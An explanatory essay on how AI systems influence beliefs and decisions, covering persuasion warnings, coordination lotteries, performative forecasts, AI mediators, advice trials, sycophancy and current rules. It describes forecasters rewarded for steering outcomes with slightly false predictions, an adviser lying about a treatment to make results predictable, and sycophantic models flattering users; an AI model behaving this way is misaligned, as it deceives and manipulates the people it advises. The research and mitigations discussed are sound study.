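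In the second experiment, some people also read which side the model would argue for. This made no significant difference, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the two warnings worked equally well. If a general warning does protect people about as much as a detailed one, disclosure would be easier.

People who had read a warning still shifted their views about half as much as people who hadn't. Some of that shift may have come from good arguments that people were right to accept, but the experiments can't separate those from arguments that worked in spite of the warning. So knowing about an attempt to persuade doesn't guarantee protection from it.

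The warnings didn't significantly reduce trust in AI generally, but Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether they also weaken helpful persuasion. If a warning made patients half as likely to follow the treatment adviser when it recommended a switch to B, the benefit of its advice would fall from 0.20 to 0.10 per patient. The loss may be smaller for an honest adviser, because the warnings in the experiments mentioned manipulation and bias, while an honest adviser could say that it is going to recommend a treatment and give its reasons.

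Evidence about what people want is weaker than it first looks. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* analysed short descriptions that 1,500 people in 75 countries had written of how an AI should behave. Without being asked about influence, 265 of them (18%) objected to AI that tries to influence users, 12 wanted it, 5 had mixed views and the other 1,218 didn't mention it. The category also includes complaints about bias, so some of the 265 may have wanted a neutral AI and had no objection to one that changes minds with good evidence. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers agreed only moderately.

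Some respondents wanted an AI to urge distressed users to seek help or to encourage people to care about others, though they didn't call this influence. Many also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request, with phrases such as "unless explicitly requested by the user". They mostly applied this distinction to things like rude language or sounding human, but consent to influence would work the same way. A patient who gets balanced information by default could still ask the adviser to recommend a treatment and argue for it.

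## Coordination: changing beliefs about what other people will do

Two drivers approaching a narrow bridge from opposite ends can't decide what to do independently, the way a patient with balanced information can choose a treatment. Each driver should wait if the other car is coming and go if it isn't. However much traffic data an app had, it would give them no reason to drive differently unless it changed what each expected the other to do.

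### A lottery at the bridge

Suppose each driver scores the possible outcomes like this:

| | Other driver waits | Other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 6 | 2 |
| You go | 7 | 0 |

If both drivers wait, they lose a little time waving each other on. If both go, they meet in the middle and one of them has to reverse.

With no app and nothing to tell them apart, the drivers can settle into a pattern in which each waits two times in three. Waiting scores an average of 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2, or about 4.67, and going scores 2/3 × 7, which is the same. Neither driver can do better by changing alone, so the pattern is a *Nash equilibrium*, even though both drivers go in one meeting out of nine.

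A sign giving priority to one direction would prevent these standoffs. One driver would score 7 and the other 2, an average of 4.5. That is slightly less than before, because the drivers would never both wait and score 6 each.

In 1974 Robert Aumann described an arrangement that can do better, now called a *correlated equilibrium*. The app picks one of the three outcomes that avoid a standoff, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only that driver's own part. If both obey, each scores 6, 7 or 2 equally often, an average of 5. Neither gains by disobeying:

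- A driver told to go knows that the other has been told to wait. Going scores 7 and waiting scores 6.
- A driver told to wait knows that the other is equally likely to be waiting or going. Waiting scores (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going scores (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

Now suppose the app showed both drivers the whole draw. Whenever it told both to wait, each could see that going would score 7 instead of 6 if the other waited. If they fell back on their old habit of waiting two times in three, they would average 4.67 in those cases. Their overall average would be (7 + 2 + 4.67)/3, or about 4.56, which is less than the 4.67 they would average without the app. The gain therefore depends on hiding part of the draw from each driver, but both can know the three outcomes, the odds, and the rule that each sees only one part.

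The earlier result that information never makes a person's decisions worse on average, because they can ignore it, applies to one person deciding alone. A driver who secretly saw the whole draw would gain by going whenever the app told both to wait, and would average 5.33, while the other driver would drop to 3.67. Both drivers lose when each sees the draw and knows that the other sees it too.

The app can do a little better by telling both drivers to wait in half of all meetings and telling each driver to go while the other waits in a quarter, which gives each driver 5.25 on average. It can't tell both to wait more often than that. At 60%, for example, a driver told to wait would be 75% sure that the other was waiting too, and would do better by going.

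An effect ban on beliefs forbids all of these lotteries because they change what drivers expect each other to do. Without the app, a driver expects the other to wait with probability 67%. With the equal lottery, this rises to 100% when the driver is told "go" and falls to 50% when the driver is told "wait". Under the ban, each driver gets a third of a point less per meeting than with the equal lottery, and the standoffs return.

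A regulator who counted each driver's decisions separately would find no influence, because each driver waits two times in three with or without the app. The app changes only the correlation between their decisions. It also doesn't help a driver who is the only one using it. If the other driver still waits two times in three, waiting and going both score 4.67, whatever message the app sends.

### Does the app manipulate the drivers?

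If a developer trained the app on successful crossings, its reward would depend on what the drivers expected, and the graphical test would show a possible control incentive. But the developer can write the lottery into the code instead of training the app. The app then influences everyone who uses it without being rewarded for it. An incentive ban reduces helpfulness less here than it did for the fractions tutor, which has to learn from its pupils which explanations work. The loss would be greater on real roads, where an app might need to learn how often drivers ignore it in the rain.

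On the rational persuasion account, "wait" is fair evidence. A driver who knows the odds can work out what the message implies, and can check a published log of past draws even without time to check this one. But the app deliberately withholds a fact that would change the driver's decision. The prosecutor in the earlier example also chose what the judge would learn, and the judge ended up no better off. Here the drivers do better because of what the app leaves out, so requiring honest systems to always disclose every relevant fact would hurt the drivers it was meant to protect.

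Consent also favours the app if the drivers give it before setting out, when both would choose an average of 5 over 4.67 or 4.56. But a driver who has just been told to wait at the bridge would like to know whether the other car is waiting too, and the app has to withhold that. The smoker who asked an assistant in January to nag them in February could reasonably change their mind, since the health at risk was their own, whereas a driver who changes their mind at the bridge is asking the app to break an agreement with the other driver.

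### Forecasts that come true because people hear them

At the bridge, a system that only made forecasts would be little safer than one that told drivers what to do. "The northbound car will go first" comes true if both drivers hear and believe it, and so does "the southbound car will go first". A forecast that each driver will wait with probability 2/3 is also accurate, but it leaves them no better off than they were without the app.

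Forecasts that affect what they predict are called *performative*. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the debate about them to 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people's reactions to a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a forecast can affect events and still turn out right. Their proofs left open what a forecaster should do when several different forecasts would each turn out right if made public.

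Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast. If the AI announces probability p, the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast is accurate when f(p) = p, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the newspaper rewards the AI for a low Brier score, the measure of forecasting error used earlier. The formula gives these results:

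| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Among the accurate forecasts, 10% and 90% earn the same reward, although one leaves the bank fairly safe and the other makes a run very likely. The highest reward goes to a forecast that is slightly false and nearly guarantees a run. The Brier score rewards honesty only when the forecast can't change the outcome. When it can, the AI also gains by making the outcome easier to predict.

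Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule of this kind avoids the problem in every case. For a yes-or-no question, if there is a known limit on how strongly people react, a rule can be designed to bring the highest-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an accurate one. Even then, the rule rewards one extreme forecast over the others and penalizes errors vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no such rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an accurate one.

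They suggest training the AI to make its forecast match the outcome, without rewarding it for changing the outcome. For instance, it could repeatedly replace its forecast with the chance of a bank run that the last forecast produced. A forecast that started at 50% would drift down to 10%, while one that started at 70% would drift up to 90%. This is an incentive ban for forecasters, and it leaves the same gap as before, since an arbitrary starting point may still decide whether there is a bank run even though nothing in the system is aiming for one.

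Requiring only that forecasts match events isn't enough either. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always learn to be *calibrated*, even when its forecasts change the events it predicts. If a forecaster is calibrated, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But calibrated forecasts may be useless. In one of his examples, forecasts that stay around 50% are almost perfectly calibrated but uninformative, even though always forecasting 0% would be wrong only 1% of the time. An outcome that is easy to predict may also be a bad one, as it is for the bank.

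The same conflict can affect the treatment adviser. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example in which treatment A works for 50% of patients and treatment B for 25%. An adviser rewarded for accurate forecasts does badly if the patient takes A, because it can't predict the result better than chance. If it falsely says that A works for only 20%, the patient takes B, whose result is easier to forecast because B usually fails. Nobody checks the lie about A, because the patient didn't take A.

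Hudson proposes asking two or more forecasters and scoring each one against the others, so that one gains only what another loses. Steering the patient toward a predictable failure then gives no forecaster an advantage, because it helps them all equally. He proves that if the forecasters know the true probabilities, and the patient judges each treatment by its most favourable forecast, the patient ends up with the better treatment. The scheme removes the reason to steer and keeps the advice, so in theory it reduces helpfulness very little. He has tested it only in a toy environment, and the proof is less reassuring if the forecasters can collude.

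Some forecasts become false because people act on them. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a government that responds to a forecast of many Covid-19 cases by imposing distancing, so that few cases occur. If the government imposes distancing only after such a warning, a forecast of few cases also turns out false, because without distancing there are many. The forecaster can avoid this by making two forecasts, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it. The government's reaction then determines which forecast applies, but doesn't make either one false.

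This works well for a government choosing a policy, but it doesn't help the drivers. "If the other car waits, you can cross" is true whoever hears it, but the drivers already know it. They need a reason to expect the other car to wait or to go, and a forecast that can't change their expectations can't give them one.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, accepts that people consult a forecaster in order to be influenced, and wants to "take away the choice rather than the influence". Suppose a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer. Because of how they would react, an answer of 10%, 80% or 90% would prove accurate if announced. A system that picks one of these is choosing her company's chance of success, which she never asked it to do, and it could learn to pick whichever answer suited some goal of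 its own.

Heitzig would instead have the system report a range set by a fixed rule. Under a mild assumption about how people react, the range runs from the chance of the event with no forecast to the accurate forecast that repeated announcements would lead to. For the bank, the system would report 10% to 30% if the chance of a run with no forecast were 30%, and 70% to 90% if it were 70%. The answer still depends on the baseline, but the system doesn't choose the baseline.

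A range would be a poor answer for the drivers at the bridge. "Either of you may go first" is accurate and neutral, but it leaves them stuck. They need somebody to decide who goes first, and they hardly care which driver it is. The lottery settles this without giving the app any discretion, as long as the draw is random.

It is uncertain how much published forecasts influence real events. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), which discusses prediction markets in elections, calls the size of the effect an open question because donors and journalists respond to polls, debates and market prices all at once.

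### An AI mediator that brought groups closer together

Both drivers want to cross, and they agree on what a good outcome looks like. People who disagree about policy have a harder problem, because they have to find something they can all support before they can act. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI mediator to help with this in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK.

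The mediator is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In groups of about five, each person privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements. Another predicted how each person would rank them, and the system used those predictions to simulate an election among the statements. The group then ranked the leading statements, privately criticised the winner, and received revised versions.

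In one experiment, groups preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, but they had some training and could earn a bonus for a winning statement. People's own views also moved closer together. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of the question, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

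Other groups read and rated each other's opinions with no mediator, and their agreement didn't change. This comparison is the most useful part of the study for judging a ban because it gives a realistic baseline. Against that baseline, the 8-point change is influence, and a strict effect ban would forbid it. The ban wouldn't necessarily forbid the statements. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of a disagreement that remains. A group could then use the statement as a starting point for a decision without anyone having changed their mind. But the people who endorsed the final statement most strongly also moved most toward the rest of the group, so a mediator may find it hard to write statements that people endorse without also changing their views.

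The machine's design partly implements an incentive ban. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), explains that the machine predicts each person's ranking of statements from the opinion that person wrote. Like the news app that earned its reward from clicks predicted for a reader's original opinions, the machine gets no credit for changing a particular person's mind. The protection is incomplete because the predictions are based on rankings that earlier participants made after reading the statements. If a statement won people over as they read it, the machine could learn to write more statements like it.

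The researchers also checked whether the machine was pushing people toward one side. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. The majority still grew more often than the minority, in about 30% of rounds compared with 20% to 26%.

In a separate assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the direction in which people's views shifted, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a small bias. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the machine doesn't check facts, so people could converge on a mistake.

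Later experiments with AI systems that join a live discussion have had mixed results. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups with an AI facilitator had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously as groups without one, and their members sent about 60% more messages agreeing with a proposed choice. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) found no significant gain in consensus when groups divided money among charities, perhaps because most groups nearly agreed anyway, but people still preferred having the facilitator.

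### Coordinating a group or steering it

The charity experiment also found that groups with one of the AI facilitators gave relatively more to an animal welfare charity than groups without a facilitator did, though nobody had asked for more money to go to animals. Judging from the transcripts, this may have happened because the facilitators' summaries often repeated unusual proposals in more formal language, which kept those proposals under consideration. The change may have been an improvement, if the groups had been overlooking a good idea, but a higher consensus score couldn't show whether it was.

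*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes a more general objection by Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's interpretation that Habermas never argued that people should organise discussion around reaching consensus. A dissenting minority may be right, but a mediator rewarded only for endorsement has no reason to let it keep disagreeing.

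Even at the bridge, where both drivers want to cross, an app can favour one of them. Suppose its owner sells a premium subscription. When a subscriber meets an ordinary driver, the app sends the subscriber first in 60% of meetings and the ordinary driver first in 20%, and tells both to wait in the other 20%. The subscriber averages 5.8, but the ordinary driver averages only 3.8, which is well below the 4.67 each would get if neither had the app.

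The ordinary driver still does best by following the app. When it says "wait", the subscriber is now going three times in four, so the ordinary driver averages 3 by waiting and 1.75 by going. If the subscriber keeps following the app, an ordinary driver who ignores it averages at most 3.6. Every message is honest in the sense that a driver who knows the odds can rely on it. So people may follow a mediator, and do worse if they ignore it, even though it has made them worse off.

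An auditor could detect the bias from a log of many meetings, though not from a single meeting. Over 300 meetings, each driver would be told to go about 100 times under the equal lottery, while the ordinary driver would be told to go about 60 times under the subscription version. The auditor could also swap the two drivers' accounts and check whether the better odds moved with the subscription. This test works for the bridge because the drivers don't differ in any relevant way. Charities do different things, so a facilitator that treated them all alike might be ignoring good reasons to favor some. For charities, it would be fairer to compare the group's decisions with those of similar groups that have no facilitator or a different one.

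A group can also end up following AI systems that aren't trying to lead it. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents played a game in which they had to converge on a way of describing things. When agents made up an eighth of the group, consensus was 8% stronger than in groups of people alone, and it formed mostly around the people's language. When agents made up most of the group, people moved toward the agents' language instead. This shift may do little harm when people care only about using the same words, but it would matter much more if they were deciding which charity to fund.

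## Advice: informing, recommending and pushing back

A mediator or a bridge app has to change what several people expect of each other. The treatment adviser has only one person to help, but its developer still has to decide how far it should go. Suppose the patient plans to take treatment A, and the adviser thinks the evidence in their case favours B. It could do any of these things:

| Step | What the patient hears |
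|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing |
| Neutral facts | How often each treatment works, and its side effects |
| Ranked options with reasons | "B comes first if you mainly want to avoid a relapse, and A if you mainly want to avoid nausea" |
| Recommendation | "I'd take B" |
| Disagreement | "You said you'd take A. I think that's a mistake, and here is why" |

The steps differ in how openly the adviser tries to change the patient's mind, but a more open attempt doesn't always have more effect. A patient may dismiss a recommendation and then worry all night about one fact about side effects.

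In the earlier calculation, all the benefit of the advice came from patients who would have taken A but switched to B. An adviser that only gives the facts can provide that benefit only if patients work out for themselves that the facts favour B, and one that agrees with whatever they already plan to do provides none.

### Why neutral facts still influence people

As the examples of side effects and survival rates showed, an adviser can sway a patient with accurate facts by choosing which ones to give and how to word them. The order of the facts can matter too. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 people in Germany who used either ChatGPT or the symptom-checking app Ada to judge how urgently someone needed care. One had been fairly sure that the symptoms weren't urgent, but was confused after ChatGPT listed the most serious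 diagnoses first. Interviewees who couldn't reconcile the advice with what they already believed often chose more urgent care.

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of detail and tone. They asked 304 American adults to rate 24 statements from 0 to 100, showed them an AI-written reply to each, and asked them to rate it again. Half the statements were factual claims and half were opinions. Brief replies had one source and one key fact, while detailed ones had at least two of each and some statistics. Each reply was also hedged ("it is not clear"), plain, or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

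Detailed replies moved people about 3.7 points further toward the AI's position than brief ones did. Plain replies, which sound the most neutral, were more persuasive than emphatic or hedged ones. They moved people 5.8 points further than hedged replies did, while emphatic replies moved people 3.4 points further. Only plain replies made people significantly more likely to change sides than hedged replies did.

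The effect of detail may be partly reasonable, because the detailed replies contained more evidence. The effect of tone is harder to defend, because the researchers changed the wording but not the evidence.

The AI was always right on the factual claims, and the share of correct answers rose from 63% to 80%. On the opinions, the researchers had the AI support the participant's view half the time and oppose it half the time, regardless of merit. The share of answers on the AI's side still rose from 50% to 65%, almost as large an increase as when the AI was telling people the truth.

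Hedged replies still influence people. People moved away from the AI's position in 23% of the trials with hedged replies and in about 18% of the others, sometimes because they had misread which side it was on. Wu and colleagues recommend matching a system's tone to how certain it is. The treatment adviser would still influence patients, but its influence would depend more on the evidence. The study's participants read one reply per statement and couldn't ask questions, so tone may matter more or less in a real conversation.

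### What a recommendation adds

Information often makes a choice feel easier. In *Impact of Decision Aids for Shared Decision-Making*, a review of aids for patients with early breast cancer, six of seven studies found that the aids reduced *decisional conflict*, which is roughly how uncertain and unsupported people feel about a choice. In a small pilot trial in *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education*, people who used a chatbot to think about genetic tests for cancer risk scored 33 out of 100 for decisional conflict, while the comparison group scored 53.

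A decision aid can also add little when counselling has already helped patients. *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults* found that an aid did not reduce patients' decisional conflict overall beyond what counselling achieved. But counselling alone had already cut the average conflict score from 57 to 10, leaving little to improve.

None of these scores shows whether people chose the right treatment. An adviser could lower a patient's conflict just by sounding sure of itself.

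In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children and asked whether each child needed a blood transfusion, neurosurgery or both. The clinicians worked under time pressure, sometimes with no AI support, sometimes with a summary of the patient's information, and sometimes with a summary followed by recommendations. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

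The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no support. With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times as high, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two displays could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the recommendations added anything.

The timing of the answers gives another reason for caution. A recommendation appeared only after the description of the case had ended, and by then most clinicians had made up their minds:

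| Final answers that were correct | No AI | Summary | Summary and recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen before the description ended | 56% | 55% | 64% |
| Chosen afterwards | 55% | 65% | 68% |

The recommendation display had its biggest lead over the summary, 9 points, among answers that clinicians chose before they could see a recommendation. Sorting explains part of the lead, because when a clinician corrected an early mistake after seeing the recommendation, that decision moved from the top row to the bottom one. But clinicians made such corrections after a correct recommendation in only 15 of 408 decisions, so luck may also explain some of it.

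Eighteen clinicians said they had considered the recommendations, and twelve said they had ignored them. One clinician thought even a wrong recommendation was useful, because it made them stop and think. A surgical trainee worried about daring to go against the AI in a real emergency.

Members of the public may have more to gain, depending on the system. In a trial alongside their interviews, Kopka and colleagues had 600 people read a real patient's description of symptoms and choose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and treatment at home. Each person then saw either Ada's or ChatGPT's advice on the case and chose again.

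| | Correct before | Correct after | Changed their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% | 17% |

Ada helped mainly by reassuring people. When home treatment was the right answer, the share who chose it rose from 13% to 37% with Ada and fell from 16% to 8% with ChatGPT. Of the 50 people who changed their choice after reading ChatGPT's advice, 39 moved to more urgent care.

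Only Ada helped people choose better, but a regulator who wanted AI systems to change as few decisions as possible would have preferred ChatGPT. A strict ban on influencing decisions would have ruled out both.

The participants imagined having the symptoms and couldn't ask follow-up questions, and the trial took place in March 2024, so it is a poor guide to the accuracy of current models. A review of 19 studies by Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, found that language models made the right choice about care 58% to 76% of the time, and laypeople 47% to 62%. But a system can be more accurate than its users and still not improve their choices if they can't tell when to believe it.

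Facts and recommendations can also work together. In *Using a decision support tool to reduce inappropriate antibiotic use*, Sievert, Gross and colleagues (2026) had 663 British adults play a game for money in which a doctor gave them antibiotics but told them to wait before taking any. In the game, all of them had a viral infection, which antibiotics can't cure, but they didn't know this. Those who also got a leaflet with facts, warning signs and the doctor's recommendation took antibiotics for fewer rounds. The effect was small, and the experiment can't show whether the facts or the recommendation helped, because the leaflet contained both.

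### Following advice without faring better

People act on personal advice from AI more often than you might expect from the medical trials. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 people in the UK. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice, compared with 60% of the control group, who had received advice about their hobbies.

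Not all of this counts as influence, since someone who was about to take up running anyway can truthfully say they followed the advice to exercise. But people were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests the model wasn't only repeating their plans back to them.

More than 60% of people also followed advice that the researchers classed as high-stakes. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people may not have adjusted their trust to the risk involved. Whether this is a failure depends on how good the advice was, since it makes sense to follow good advice even when the stakes are high. A filter trained on ratings from licensed professionals caught and removed potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of the model's messages. The researchers didn't measure whether the rest was the best advice available.

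Even so, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the control group straight after the conversation, and two to three weeks later there was no difference. People followed the model's advice slightly more often when it had access to their personal details (78% against 74%). They also felt slightly better at the follow-up than people whose advice was not personalised, but no better than those who had talked about hobbies.

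This is discouraging for anyone who wants to defend AI advice by its results, but it doesn't show that giving no advice would be as good. Everyone in the trial had a conversation, and the control group also got advice. Three weeks is also a short time for career advice to improve someone's well-being, since the benefits might take a year to appear. And since people reported their own behaviour, some may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it.

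Advice about money is easier to check against a standard. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports Taha Choukhmane's finding that following AI advice would bring people's saving, spending and investing closer to the recommendations of standard economic models. The AI gave worse advice on adjusting spending after a sudden change in income, when many people would most want help.

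*Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. This favours an adviser that explains its recommendation over one that just names a treatment, because a patient can then notice when the explanation is poor. The protection is only partial, since the earlier evidence shows that deceptive explanations can also persuade.

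### An adviser that never pushes back

*Sycophancy* means telling people what they want to hear. The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply was that the park was at fault and "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable".

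Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 online forum posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by other members. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. In the 2026 version, published in *Science*, the models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did, including when the actions involved deception or broke the law.

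The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of the disputes and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. On a 7-point scale, the sycophantic replies made people feel more in the right, by about 2 points in the imagined disputes and 1 point in the real ones. People were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively.

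Participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more eager to use it again. A developer who trained the treatment adviser on patients' ratings would therefore reward it for agreeing with patients. OpenAI suspects something similar happened with its GPT-4o update in April 2025.

One likely reason for the effect is that the sycophantic model mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. Keeping the conversation on people's own feelings could have made them surer of themselves, even if the model said nothing false.

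These two experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they actually apologised. They also compared a flattering AI with a more critical one and had no group without AI, so the difference might arise because flattery made people more stubborn, because criticism made them more generous, or both. The second possibility matters as much as the first for judging a ban, because it would mean that forbidding AI to push back removes a real benefit.

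Outsiders also thought the participant was wrong in most of the disputes, so disagreeing was usually right. An adviser can't assume that people are usually wrong. In the earlier example, the adviser agreed with 66 of the 100 patients who planned to take A, and 63 of those 66 were right. Challenging all 66 would put 63 good plans at risk to catch 3 bad ones. Stanford University (2026) reports that the researchers could make a model more critical by having it begin its answer with "wait a minute". This may help against flattery, but a more critical model isn't necessarily better at telling good plans from bad ones.

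### Taking over a belief without judging it

Even an adviser that gives good recommendations and disagrees at the right moments could leave people worse at judging for themselves. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe this as *belief offloading*, in which a person hands over the work of forming a belief to an AI system. It has three conditions:

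- *Uptake:* the person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the system said.
- *Action:* the person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- *Integration:* the belief lasts and goes on guiding what the person thinks and does.

They imagine a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket British supermarket. The newcomer keeps shopping there and comes to be seen, and to see themselves, as rather posh, although their own values might have led them to the cheaper Aldi. By contrast, someone who asks for a nearby shop with good prices and good quality has already decided what matters and leaves only the search to the chatbot.

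The definition covers a lot of sensible behaviour. A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis of diabetes, starts treatment and believes it for life would meet all three conditions if the doctor were an AI. Guingrich and colleagues say that AI differs from ordinary testimony because it generates and frames claims that the person wouldn't have reached alone, but a good doctor does that too. Whether offloading is harmful therefore depends on whether the person could have judged the question better alone, and whether they can still revise the belief later.

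The treatment adviser could do harm this way even when its recommendation is right. Suppose it recommends B because this patient cares most about avoiding a relapse. The patient remembers only that B is the better treatment, and a year later says so to a friend who has the same illness but cares most about avoiding nausea. If the adviser had asked what mattered to the patient and ranked the options on that basis, the patient could have told the friend the reason as well as the conclusion.

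Mistakes by AI models are more serious because so many people rely on the same few models. If a hundred doctors each get one patient in ten wrong for different reasons, their mistakes are scattered, and a second opinion will often catch them. A single model with the same error rate might make the same mistake with every patient of a certain kind, and asking it again wouldn't help.

The paper on belief offloading is conceptual and reports no experiment, so we don't know how often belief offloading happens. In some of the tutoring trials, people who had got answers from an AI did worse once they no longer had it, but that concerns skills more than beliefs. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, describes earlier experiments in which people relied on AI advice even when it conflicted with their own assessment and with expert advice. It also describes an experiment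 on predicting diabetes, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced this over-reliance and made decisions more accurate. That is a reason to change how an AI adviser makes recommendations before forbidding it to make them.

### What the current rules allow

None of the main rules for AI advice is meant to keep people's beliefs unchanged. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly restricts how Claude may influence people. Claude may not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's rational agency, and it may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. As a test, it says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

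Under these rules the treatment adviser can tell a patient that A looks like a mistake. It can describe a frightening side effect if the facts justify the fear, but it can't invent a deadline. The disclosure test would catch an adviser that put one figure first because that order sold more of B. The test would do less about the effects that Wu and colleagues measured, because a system can't disclose that its plain tone is persuasive if it hasn't detected the effect.

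The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, put more weight on aims. Under these versions, the model should not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or the omission of relevant facts. It should push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests, then respect the user's decision. On medical questions, it should provide useful information without giving definitive professional advice. An adviser that followed these guidelines would explain why the evidence seems to favour B, say that it has doubts about A, and leave the decision to the patient and a doctor.

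OpenAI's Model Spec included a warning against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the company released the update that made its model flatter users. A written rule about aims can fail if training rewards something else, and an incentive ban is meant to solve that problem.

Of the three, only the European Union's AI Act is a law. Its Article 5 prohibits an AI system only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must also aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. And they must lead people to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

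This leaves the treatment adviser free to inform, recommend and disagree. It would even permit the adviser to guilt-trip a patient into taking the right treatment, since this would not significantly harm the patient. It would prohibit the adviser from lying to sell a useless cure for a dangerous illness.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised a draft with very similar wording because it protected people's behaviour but not their preferences. A system might change what someone wants today and affect what they do only much later, when nobody connects the two. They proposed prohibiting the distortion of preferences as well. That would cover such cases, but it would again be difficult to tell a distorted preference from one that changed for good reasons.

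In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) accepts that the Act covers harm that builds up over time, but doubts that it will prevent a chatbot from worsening someone's mental health through months of exchanges that each seem insignificant. Krook also thinks that telling users they are talking to an AI won't solve this, because people can grow attached to a chatbot while knowing what it is, and some evidence suggests that telling them increases their trust.

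Article 5 may also fail to cover an adviser that never pushes back. If a patient has already decided on a treatment that will harm them and the adviser praises the plan, the praise doesn't change what the patient does. A court could find that honest advice would have changed the patient's mind, but it would first have to accept that the adviser should be compared with a good adviser rather than with one that said nothing.
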